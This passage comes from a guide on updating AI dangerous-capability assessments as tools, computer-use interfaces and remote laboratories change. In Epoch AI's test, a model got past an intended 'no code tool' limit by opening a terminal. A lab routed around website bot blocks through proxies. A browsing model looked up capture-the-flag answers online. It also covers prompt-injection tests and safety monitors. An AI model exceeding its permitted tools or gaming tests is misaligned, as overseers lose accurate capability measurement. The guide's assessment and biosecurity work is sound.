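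The tools' subject area also matters. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's data and 90% of server downloads. Rapid growth there is relevant to an assessment of hacking ability but has little bearing on one of biology. Among finance tools, Stein found a small but fast-growing category of servers that can make payments, which rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The model in the first section's example could have used one of these servers to pay for its website.

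### How well models use real MCP tools

A new tool extends what a model can do only if the model can use it. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 231 tasks using 11 real MCP servers, in areas such as route planning, financial analysis and 3D design. Programs checked the results, in some cases against live data. The best model, GPT-5, completed 44% of the tasks. *The Tool Decathlon*, or Toolathlon (2025), set 108 longer tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, completing 39% of them, and took about 20 rounds of tool calls per task.

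Those scores are out of date. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69% on MCP Atlas, a set of 1,000 tasks from Scale AI that uses 36 real servers, and several stronger generations of models have followed. An assessor who decided in 2025 that models were too poor at using tools for new servers to matter should drop that assumption for any recent model.

These benchmarks compare different models on the same tools, but an assessor updating the assessment of one model needs to compare its performance with different tools. Luo and colleagues ran one such experiment and found that scores tended to fall when they connected extra servers that a task didn't need. The extra tool descriptions take up space in the text the model reads, and the model has more chances to pick the wrong tool.

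Anthropic's remedy was Tool Search, which loads a tool's description only when the model needs it. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the company, this can save more than 85% of the space used when there are many servers. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, gives accuracy results from its internal tests with large collections of tools. Tool Search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%.

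Opus 4's weights and tools stayed the same in that comparison, so its 25-point gain came only from a better way of presenting the tools. A tester who connected every available server the old way would have underestimated the model. It is safer to run the test twice, once with a few tools chosen for the task and once with the full collection behind a search function, and keep the higher score.

### Choosing which additions to test

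Nobody can test 78,140 listings, let alone their combinations, but an assessor can rule out most of them by asking four questions about each new server, skill or protocol change.

The assessor checks whether the addition supplies a missing step by comparing it with the logs of failed runs and with the list of assumptions that the old result depends on. For Model K, anything that helps turn the crash into control of the server deserves attention.

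**Can the model use the tool to change something in the real world?** Reading a bank balance is less serious than transferring the money. Stein makes the same distinction and adds that general tools, such as browsers, give a model more options than tools tied to one service.

**Does it remove a human check?** Some additions let a job continue where a person used to approve a step, carry it out or notice a problem. Stein treats this autonomy as part of how people set up an agent, separate from its tools. That separation is harder to maintain now that servers can run long jobs in the background and notify agents of events.

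Useful signs that an integration reaches many users are a place in a major product's directory, a setting that is on by default and a fast-rising install count. Claude's directory grew from over 75 connectors around the end of 2025 to over 950 in July 2026, and Anthropic reported that millions of people used them every day.

The table applies the questions to Model K, whose assessment concerns breaking into networks. Apart from Tasks, the additions are invented.

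| Addition | Missing step? | Real-world effect? | Removes a human check? | Many users? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another calendar server | No | Minor | No | Perhaps | Note it and move on |
| Server that runs a debugger | Yes, it shows why the software crashed | Only on the machine it runs on | No | Few | Test now |
| Skill on turning crashes into attacks | Yes | Only with other tools | Yes, if an expert used to give this advice | Yes, if on by default | Test now, together with the debugger |
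| Tasks | Possibly, if runs failed for lack of time | No | Partly, since nobody has to supervise a long job | Yes | Repeat the test with longer runs |
| Payment server | No, the target is already on the network | Yes | Yes, if it pays without asking | Growing | Pass to whoever assesses fraud or self-replication |

A "yes" to the first question should be enough to justify a test, even if hardly anyone uses the tool, because an attacker needs only one copy. The number of users mostly affects how soon to run the test and how much harm a wrong answer could do. An addition that supplies no missing step but removes a human check also deserves a test if the safety argument relies on that check. Popularity alone doesn't justify a test, so the calendar server can wait even if many people start using it.

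Assessors shouldn't wait for official versions of a tool. Somebody published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on 5 December 2024, less than two weeks after MCP's launch. Stein notes that Anthropic added its own calendar connection the following April and OpenAI did so in August. Anyone watching public code sites therefore had at least four months' warning. That much warning would be valuable for a riskier tool, such as one that operated laboratory equipment.

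This screening works only for tools that somebody publishes. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Stein warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own as they need them. A model that writes software well can build a tool such as a debugger during a task, so testers should give it a terminal and enough time to build what it lacks, and record the tools it makes along with the ones they provide.

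## Tracking interfaces that let models operate computers

MCP registries list only tools built for models. Computer-use software lets a model work with programs built for people, by showing it the screen and turning its replies into mouse and keyboard actions. A model can then fill in a form on a website that doesn't support MCP. An assessor therefore also has to follow how well models handle screens and how good the computer-use software has become.

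### The loop and how errors build up

The software first takes a screenshot. It may add an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen. The model reads this input and replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The software carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the loop. In the tests that *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes, the loop ends when the model finishes, a program crashes or the model reaches its step limit.

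One short task, which the research group Epoch AI quotes from a benchmark, is to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. A model might do it in six steps:

1. Scroll the strip of slide previews to the end.
2. Click the second-to-last slide.
3. Hold Shift and click the last slide.
4. Press Ctrl+C to copy both.
5. Press Ctrl+V to paste the copies.
6. Press Ctrl+S to save.

Suppose the click in step 2 lands one slide too high. The remaining steps all work, and the model saves a presentation with three new slides instead of two. The screenshot after step 3 shows three highlighted slides, so a model that checks it could still notice the mistake and click again.

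If the model never repairs a mistake, the chances of success at each step multiply, as with the twenty-step job in the first section. At 98% per step, the six-step task succeeds about 89% of the time and a 50-step task only about 36%. Raising the per-step rate to 99.5%, a change hardly anyone would notice in a single click, more than doubles the success rate of the 50-step task, to about 78%.

An interface can also help without making the first attempt at any step more reliable. If it helps the model catch and fix half of its errors, the 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time instead of 36%. Cutting the task to 25 steps, for example with keyboard shortcuts or a script, also raises the success rate to about 60%.

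In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14% of the tasks, averaging 318 steps per task. If every step had the same independent chance of success, that would mean roughly 99.4% reliability per step. Real errors are less uniform, and basic clicking wasn't the main problem. Models lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and fixing mistakes, so a scaffold that makes a model check its work might help more than one that makes its clicks more accurate.

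### Why a list of integrations understates a model's reach

A model that operates a computer through its screen can use a program without the program's maker building an integration. Operator, the web-browsing assistant that OpenAI launched in January 2025, worked from screenshots "without needing any special integration with the sites themselves", according to The Decoder. One *OSWorld 2.0* task involves an outdated expenses website of the kind that many companies still run and that nobody is likely to build a connector for.

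Some websites block models that operate computers. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists obstacles the lab ran into with its OSWorld benchmarks, including CAPTCHAs, blocked network addresses and shopping sites that blocked the model as a bot. The lab got past some of them by routing traffic through proxies, and a determined user could do the same.

Screen control can also give a model a tool that the tester meant to leave out. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4 had installed Python packages for handling spreadsheets during a test in which its scaffold gave it no tool for running code. The test computer ran Ubuntu Linux, which comes with a terminal that any user can open. A configuration record that listed "screen control only, no terminal" would have been wrong for this test.

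For a model with screen control, the record should therefore state which programs the computer has, whether the model can install more, which accounts it is logged in to and which sites block it. It should also give the form of the screenshots, the actions available and the step limit. If Model K from the earlier example gets screen control, its assessor has to consider every security program with a graphical interface, not just those with a connector.

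### OSWorld and its successor

The usual measure of how well models operate computers is *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks on real operating systems, such as exporting a spreadsheet or editing an image. A program checks the final state of the computer, so any route to the right result counts. The median task takes a person about two minutes. College students completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at the time completed 12%, according to the benchmark tracker LLM Stats.

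GReverse, a technology site, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's OSWorld score in October 2024 as 14.9%. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the benchmark team's official results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% by March 2026, about the human level. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, and the top entry, an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, scored 90.2%.

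These scores left little room for improvement, but the tasks were mostly short. *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A model may have to gather receipts from an email account and a bank website, fill in an expense claim, and then revise it when a new message arrives. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The strict score counts only tasks in which the model passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed.

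The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. The strongest models did best on tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and every model plotted scored zero on tasks that take longer than 163 minutes. Within months, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial, according to Steel.dev, which tracks published scores and also lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% partial.

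The two newer scores aren't directly comparable with the first ones or with each other, because Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading, while OpenAI used an offline subset and simulated the delays of real use. Still, the strict score roughly doubled, and the grading changes would have to be very generous to produce a rise that large. An assessor who used the June figures to argue that models can't finish long jobs on a computer should reassess that conclusion.

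For a danger assessment, the partial score can be as informative as the strict one, because a model that completes only three-quarters of a task may need just a few minutes of a person's help to finish it.

### Better models or better interfaces

The leaderboard that Yutori copies includes pairs of results that share either the model or the software around it. In the table, "standard setup" means the model worked from screenshots without extra software. Runs were limited to 100 steps unless the table gives another limit.

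| What changed | What stayed the same | Earlier or simpler setup | Later or fuller setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2.5 framework added | OpenAI's o3 | 23.0% | 56.0% |
| Pointer Agent framework added | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| Step limit raised from 15 to 100 | o3, standard setup | 9.1% | 23.0% |
| o3 replaced by GPT-5 | GTA1 framework | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 replaced by Sonnet 4.6 | Standard setup | 41.4% | 72.1% |

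Both sources of improvement are large. The Agent S2.5 framework more than doubled o3's score without changing the model's weights. In that framework, o3 scored 39.0% with only 15 steps, compared with 23.0% with 100 steps in the standard setup.

Agent S2.5 raised o3's score by 33 points, removing about 43% of its failures. Pointer Agent raised Sonnet 4.6's score by only nine points, but Sonnet 4.6 had far fewer failures left to fix, and the framework removed about 34% of them. These two results can't establish a trend, because the frameworks differ and only Pointer Agent let the model run code. But they do give assessors reason to doubt that stronger models no longer need good interfaces.

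*OSWorld 2.0* includes a more controlled comparison that varied only how many actions a model could take before the next screenshot. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks with one action at a time and 18.2% with several. The difference is about five tasks, and the partial scores were almost identical (49.1% and 48.9%), so it may be due to chance.

For many other scores, the cause of the gain can't be determined. The record entry, at 90.2%, is listed without the name of the model the agent uses. Some frameworks add a second model to find things on the screen, so a gain that seems to come from better software may come partly from that model. Most entries are also based on a single run.

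The benchmark has also changed. XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems in July 2025, and Epoch AI found that the lab had since changed about 10% of the task instructions. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. OpenAI reported a score of 38.1% for a model in January 2025, but the version available to developers scored at most 31.3% when XLANG Lab ran it that July.

A model may score higher on OSWorld without getting better at handling screens. Epoch AI judged that a model could do about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and that in another 30% it could replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. To measure what screen control adds, an assessor should run the same model with only a terminal, with only the screen, and with both.

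### What OpenAI re-tested when it added tools

OpenAI's 2025 launches show how a developer updates its capability assessments when it adds the interface itself. In February it released deep research, an early version of o3 that it had trained to browse the web. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model could search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code on a computer without internet access. OpenAI wrote new tests for privacy and for prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. It also ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests, many with and without the browser.

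Hacking scores rose the most with a browser. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI gave the model twelve attempts at each challenge and found that it solved 55% of the college-level challenges without a browser and 91% with one. On professional challenges, the browser raised the rate from 47% to 70%.

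But the logs showed that the model had often found hints or complete solutions online. OpenAI removed those attempts and calculated the success rate for single tries. The college-level rate with browsing fell from 57% to 39% and the professional rate from 30% to 18%, both within the margin of error of the rates without a browser. OpenAI concluded that most of the gain came from looking up answers.

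That conclusion is right for attacks on unknown flaws, which have no published solutions. But an attacker targeting a company that hasn't fixed a well-known flaw would look up a published attack. An assessor should keep both scores and decide which one matches the threat.

The browser made less difference in biology. It raised scores by four points on unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and barely at all on questions about troubleshooting published procedures. OpenAI rated deep research Medium risk overall, but wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of the High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

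In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model behind Operator with one based on o3 but kept the interface. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported new results for refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection and whether Operator asked the user before important actions. The new version asked in 94% of the test cases where it should have, up from 92%.

OpenAI gave Operator the same rating as o3 for dangerous capabilities, below High, arguing that it had added little training and given Operator no built-in terminal or coding environment. It confirmed that the new version scored lower than o3 on biology tests, but the addendum reports no new hacking results. This reasoning is weaker for the interface than for the weights, because some websites let visitors run code, so a browser may partly replace the missing terminal.

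ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025. It combined deep research's skills with Operator's visual browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that it was also a new model in the o3 family, so the launch changed the weights and the tools together. OpenAI repeated its tests in biology, hacking and AI research. Because it had made the hacking tests considerably harder, it also ran o3 on the new version for comparison.

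The model's hacking and AI research results were about the same as o3's. But for hacking, OpenAI focused on results without web browsing, to stop the model from looking up solutions, and ran the tests on a Linux system without a graphical display. The hacking tests therefore covered the terminal but not the visual browser, and didn't measure what screen control adds to hacking.

Some of the biology tests did use the whole product. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used ChatGPT itself to test a version trained not to refuse. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required gathering and analysing many sources. Of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

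This is modest evidence. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, and a model with o3's average success rate would get four or more right by luck about 5% of the time. The product also seemed to change while SecureBio was testing it. ChatGPT agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long chains of searches, and it then scored below o3 on two other question sets. A tester who saw only those sets might have concluded that the new tools made the model worse.

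### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and this one was somewhat better. OpenAI argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together push a model over the threshold.

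If an assessor compares each new version only with the previous one, small changes can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals. Measuring the cumulative change avoids this.

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. Because of this classification, OpenAI added stronger safeguards, including monitors that scan users' messages, the agent's tool calls and its answers. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI's safety argument now rested on those safeguards and not only on the model's lack of ability. OpenAI later took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

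At launch, OpenAI limited what the terminal could download, turned off ChatGPT's memory and made the agent pause on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. It wrote that it might revisit all three restrictions, so each belongs on an assessment's list of assumptions that would invalidate the result if they changed.

In 2026, OpenAI again changed the model and the interface together, with GPT-6 Astra and the faster Codex. In simulations on *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task for Astra, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those speeds, Astra could attempt twelve such tasks in Model K's eight hours, and Sol could attempt six. A limit stated only in hours therefore allows more work as interfaces get faster, so testers should also record the number of steps.

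### When someone else builds the interface

OpenAI could test its own interfaces before launch, but it had no such control over Auto-GPT or over Agent S2.5, an interface from another company, Simular. Agent S2.5's score of 56.0% on OSWorld with o3 appeared ten weeks after OpenAI had carried o3's rating over to Operator. The result shows that outsiders could greatly improve how well o3 operated a computer before OpenAI had tested the combination. It doesn't show that o3 had become more dangerous, because OSWorld measures office work.

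Outside developers also combine kinds of access that the model's developer may have tested separately. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that gives a model both a command line and screen control (through an MCP server) on the same computer. The scaffold's makers ran it with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus.

A third party's interface may also lack the original product's protections. If a developer has trained a model to ask before it buys something, that behavior stays in the weights, although further training could remove it. Other protections, such as pausing when the user looks away or blocking certain websites, are part of the product's own software. An assessor who relies on such software protections should check whether people can use the same model outside that product.

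Public leaderboards give some warning of new interfaces. XLANG Lab itself runs the agents on its verified list and publishes their code, so when a model that has already been assessed appears there in a new framework, testers can often download the framework and rerun the old dangerous-capability tests with it. But criminals and companies with private interfaces have no reason to submit them.

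## Tracking laboratories that can be run remotely

A biology assessment may rest on the assumption that a model's users cannot order laboratory work. Some laboratories now take orders through software, so a model that can call tools may be able to submit an experiment, read the results and plan the next one.

A cloud laboratory is a highly automated laboratory that customers run remotely through software. A self-driving laboratory uses an algorithm to choose each new experiment from the results so far, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. A contract research service also takes outside orders, but people do the bench work. Cloud and self-driving laboratories overlap, and Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, found no generally accepted definition of either term.

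### How an order becomes data

Suppose a customer wants to know which of ten salt solutions helps a cell extract make the most of a harmless glowing protein. Going by the stages that Brockmann and colleagues describe, the order would run roughly like this:

1. The customer opens an account, giving a name, an employer or university, and payment details.
2. The customer enters the experiment in the laboratory's software, including the solutions, amounts, temperature and time.
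3. The software turns this into a machine-readable protocol, which states exactly how much of each liquid goes into which well of a plastic plate. It may reject impossible instructions, such as more liquid than a well can hold.
4. The customer posts samples, or the laboratory uses its own stock. Staff load the materials.
5. Robots mix the liquids, keep them warm and measure the glow. The customer can often follow the data in near real time and change the instructions.
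6. The laboratory returns a report and sometimes ships the products.

Staff can check an order when they accept the customer, when they adapt the protocol to their instruments and when they load the materials. The last two checks mostly concern whether the experiment will work, so somebody has to ask separately whether the laboratory should run it. A language model can write the protocol, read the data and decide what to try next in place of the customer.

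### What models have done in real laboratories

In early 2023, a tester gave GPT-4 chemistry tools and had it plan syntheses. Coscientist, a research system from the same year, connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the system designed, carried out and optimised chemical reactions on automated hardware, including a standard reaction type for joining organic molecules.

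In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a cloud laboratory in Boston, announced a much larger experiment with GPT-5 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, 2026). The aim was to make a glowing test protein as cheaply as possible using cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 wrote 78 recipes for each plate, and the laboratory made four copies of every recipe. Fixed programs rejected designs that broke the laboratory's rules and turned the rest into robot runs. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours and measured their glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next batch. Over six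 rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes.

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the earlier record, called it "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

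People did a good deal of the work, though. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot procedures and prepared and loaded the materials. When GPT-5's notes flagged very different yields from copies of the same recipe, staff reformulated some of the solutions, and the typical variation fell from over 40% to 17%. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, and staff bought the ones that were commercially available. They also retested some of the best recipes by hand in small tubes, the type of container on which the $422 figure is based.

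Some of the saving probably came from changes other than GPT-5's recipes. Based on the paper's figures, a litre of the old reaction cost about $1,680 and a litre of the cheapest new one about $1,280. Cheaper reagents explain only about $65 of that difference. Nearly all the rest comes from using less cell extract and DNA, and the laboratory added the same reduced amounts to every reaction as part of its standard procedure. The higher yield also lowered the cost per gram, but staff had meanwhile improved the extract and the DNA, so the increase in yield can't all be attributed to GPT-5.

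The fourth round is the most interesting for an assessor. Before it, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software, more detailed results and the paper describing the earlier record. Performance jumped, but this was also the first round with the improved extract and DNA, so nobody can tell how much the new tools contributed. To find out, Smith and colleagues would have had to run the same round with the new materials but without the new tools.

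The researchers found basic design errors in only two of the 480 plates. That error rate is for GPT-5 and the checking software combined. The researchers had asked for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the checks.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) described AutoDNA, a newer system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turns requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Its agents write code for the instruments, which GPT-5 did not do at Ginkgo. In demonstrations, AutoDNA optimised DNA synthesis, and stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. It did not handle living cells or animals.

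| Stage | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | People | People |
| Design the experiments | GPT-5 | AI agents |
| Write the robot instructions | Staff wrote the procedures; fixed software added GPT-5's recipes | AI agents; software tested the code in a simulation |
| Prepare and load materials | People | People |
| Interpret the results | GPT-5, with some human guidance | People, for at least some results |
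| Fix problems | People | People, after a few equipment failures |

Two cases from June 2026 also concern robot instructions. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model older than GPT-5, write scripts for a liquid-handling robot. In three laboratory experiments, the robot followed the scripts and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) introduced AutoLabs, which translates a scientist's goal into instructions the robot can follow. The laboratory built it because setting up an experiment on such a robot is slow.

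Robots can also do some laboratory work that used to require manual skill. Chan and colleagues report that BioMARS, which combines AI agents with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people did by hand. AI developers are also opening laboratories. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that Anthropic opened one for biology in September 2026.

### What text-based tests leave out

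On one test of virology laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The test measured only answers to questions, so these scores don't show that the model could run a virology laboratory better than a virologist.

Physical skill is the most obvious thing a model's score leaves out. A model can explain how to keep a dish of cells free of contamination, but someone with steady hands and some practice has to do it. A good score may therefore overstate what a beginner could achieve with the model's help.

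Written tests also don't measure how well a model learns from real data. GPT-5 designed its first round of recipes at Ginkgo from its training alone, with no examples or earlier results, which is roughly what a written test would have measured. The best cost per gram then fell in every later round. A written test can therefore understate what the model would achieve with a laboratory attached.

A correct protocol from a model is of little use to someone without the equipment to run it. It becomes more useful when a laboratory starts accepting remote orders, even though the model's score on the written test stays the same.

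### Whether models help beginners at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled trial of physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models plus the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow, including measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA.

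Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although that could also be chance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant (80% against 63%).

When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty is in seeing how the steps are done.

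The trial can't rule out a sizeable effect on finishing the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also from mid-2025, several generations ago.

Other studies tested planning and analysis without laboratory work. Chan and colleagues summarise an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet alone, and an exercise by the research institute RAND that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, however, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

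If models help much more at a screen than at a bench, a laboratory that people control from a screen could turn some bench work into screen work. No trial has measured this. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their result to models with added tools, such as software that automates laboratory work. An assessor can use their trial as evidence about beginners doing their own bench work in 2025, but not about beginners who use a robot to do it.

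### A threshold that depends on equipment

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities into three tiers. In Tier 1, the model offers little more than public information does, or gives minor help to experts. In Tier 2, it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

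A model reaches Tier 3 if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI gives the example of a model that handles everything from design to deployment by itself.

Under the second definition, a model's tier can depend on equipment that its developer neither makes nor controls. A new laboratory interface enlarges A(t), the set of configurations people can build, and so may raise C(t). If a model could already do every other part of the cycle, automating the last manual step would put it in Tier 3 without any change to its weights.

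None of the systems above comes close to that example. People loaded the materials in both the Ginkgo and AutoDNA work, and an entire cycle would involve much more than one well-equipped laboratory. But "without human intervention" makes the criterion all or nothing, so if a tester records only that the model isn't in Tier 3, a later assessor can't tell how many steps still needed people. A dated list of those steps would show this.

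An assessor also has to interpret the phrase "can be connected". It is more useful to limit the phrase to equipment that exists and that a determined user could reach, because no test could settle the question if it included any equipment that somebody might invent. An assessor who adopts this narrower reading should say so, and will have to check the answer again as laboratories change.

### How many laboratories there are and who can use them

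Ireland (2022) wrote in the Guardian article *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science* that, in theory, anyone with a laptop and a credit card could use the equipment at two American cloud laboratory companies, Emerald and Strateos.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written soon after the Ginkgo experiment, counts only a handful that outside scientists can use, mainly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo. The post was a response to a podcast guest who had put the number at "dozens, maybe a hundred". A 2025 RAND report had identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide, but the post's author thinks most of them serve only their owners.

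Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff ask customers what they are trying to do while working with them to get a protocol running. The author worries more about contract research services, where people can handle unusual, small-scale jobs that are poorly suited to robots.

Brockmann and colleagues are less confident about supervision. New biotechnology companies often know little about the rules on exporting dangerous materials and know-how. Brockmann and colleagues think limited screening might not deter a motivated customer who can hide their identity and intentions, such as a state ordering through a legitimate university. They also expect a cloud laboratory to help with only some stages of a weapons programme, and think military-scale production there would very probably attract attention.

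### Does automation remove the skill barrier?

People who think access is narrow point out that customers still need to know some biology. Brockmann and colleagues (2025) wrote that users need laboratory experience to set an experiment's objectives properly and to see where it might fail. Remote users can't look at the samples during an experiment, and robots for some techniques don't exist yet. The machines also need maintenance, hence the title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

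The opposing argument is that the person placing the order needs less and less of this knowledge. A model can now supply part of it, as GPT-5 did when it noticed unreliable measurements and suggested missing ingredients. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that makes a stronger claim, that people overrate the importance of hands-on skill. The trial with beginners provides some support for this. More than half of those with only the internet managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher.

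Both sides can be right, because automation shifts the skill from the person making the request to others. Turner observes that human expertise still supports AutoDNA even when the requester has none. At present that expertise belongs to the staff who built the laboratory, stock it and repair it, and who could refuse a suspicious job. The barrier gets lower when a customer can benefit from the staff's skill without dealing with them.

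On the current evidence, the narrow-access view better describes today's commercial cloud laboratories. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it depends on high prices, awkward software and long conversations with staff, all of which providers have commercial reasons to get rid of. It also leaves out people who buy their own machines. The Forum post mentions liquid-handling robots for about $16,000 that open-source software can control. Buyers still need to know some biology and will run into hardware problems, but no laboratory staff will ask about their plans.

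### Screening customers and experiments

AutoDNA first runs the code for its instruments in a simulation. This can catch errors such as measuring a sample that hasn't been loaded yet, but it won't catch a dangerous experiment that is specified correctly. James Zou wrote in a commentary published alongside the AutoDNA paper, and quoted by Turner, that "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Ginkgo's checking software has the same limit, because it tests whether a design is valid and whether the robots can run it.

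The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that with AutoDNA, "you're not in the loop" once the work begins. Haibo Chen, one of its creators, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must authorise and a way to pause experiments in progress.

Most proposals for cloud laboratories borrow from the practices of companies that make DNA to order. The Forum post recommends that providers verify who their customers are and screen both the DNA and the protocols they submit. It also calls for common standards, ideally worldwide, so that a customer whom one laboratory refuses can't go to another. Turner adds that laboratories should record who authorised each experiment, and points to RAND's work on software barriers that would restrict AI agents' use of biological tools.

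People with their own robots still need materials, so DNA suppliers can also act as a check on them. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that US law require screening of every order for synthetic DNA or RNA longer than 50 units, with customer verification and mandatory reports when a customer fails the legitimacy check.

An assessor who relies on a laboratory's screening as a safeguard should test it with the model connected. Turner recommends testing the complete system, including whether its screening identifies prohibited experiments before they run. The result applies only to that laboratory's procedures at the time of the test, so the assessor should enter it in the configuration record next to the model version.

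Assessors can also watch for particular changes at the laboratories themselves:

- A provider lets new customers order without talking to staff.
- A provider offers an MCP server or another interface that models can call directly.
- A laboratory starts running robot instructions that a customer's model wrote, where it previously accepted only values for its own templates.
- Robots take over loading, refilling or repairs.
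- Prices fall far enough for an individual to pay.

A change in who can sign up to use a remote laboratory may matter more than a better robot. GPT-5 could run thousands of experiments on Ginkgo's robots because OpenAI and Ginkgo had agreed to work together. If anyone with an account could connect a model to those robots, the capability assessment would need to change.

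## Measuring what a new scaffold adds to the same model

An assessor who wants to know what a new scaffold adds to a model has to keep everything else the same. When GPT-5's recipes improved in the fourth round at Ginkgo, nobody could tell whether the new tools or the new materials had helped, because the researchers had changed both at once. The question of what a scaffold adds comes up often, because scaffolds are software and their makers update them constantly. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for each of five open-source coding scaffolds.

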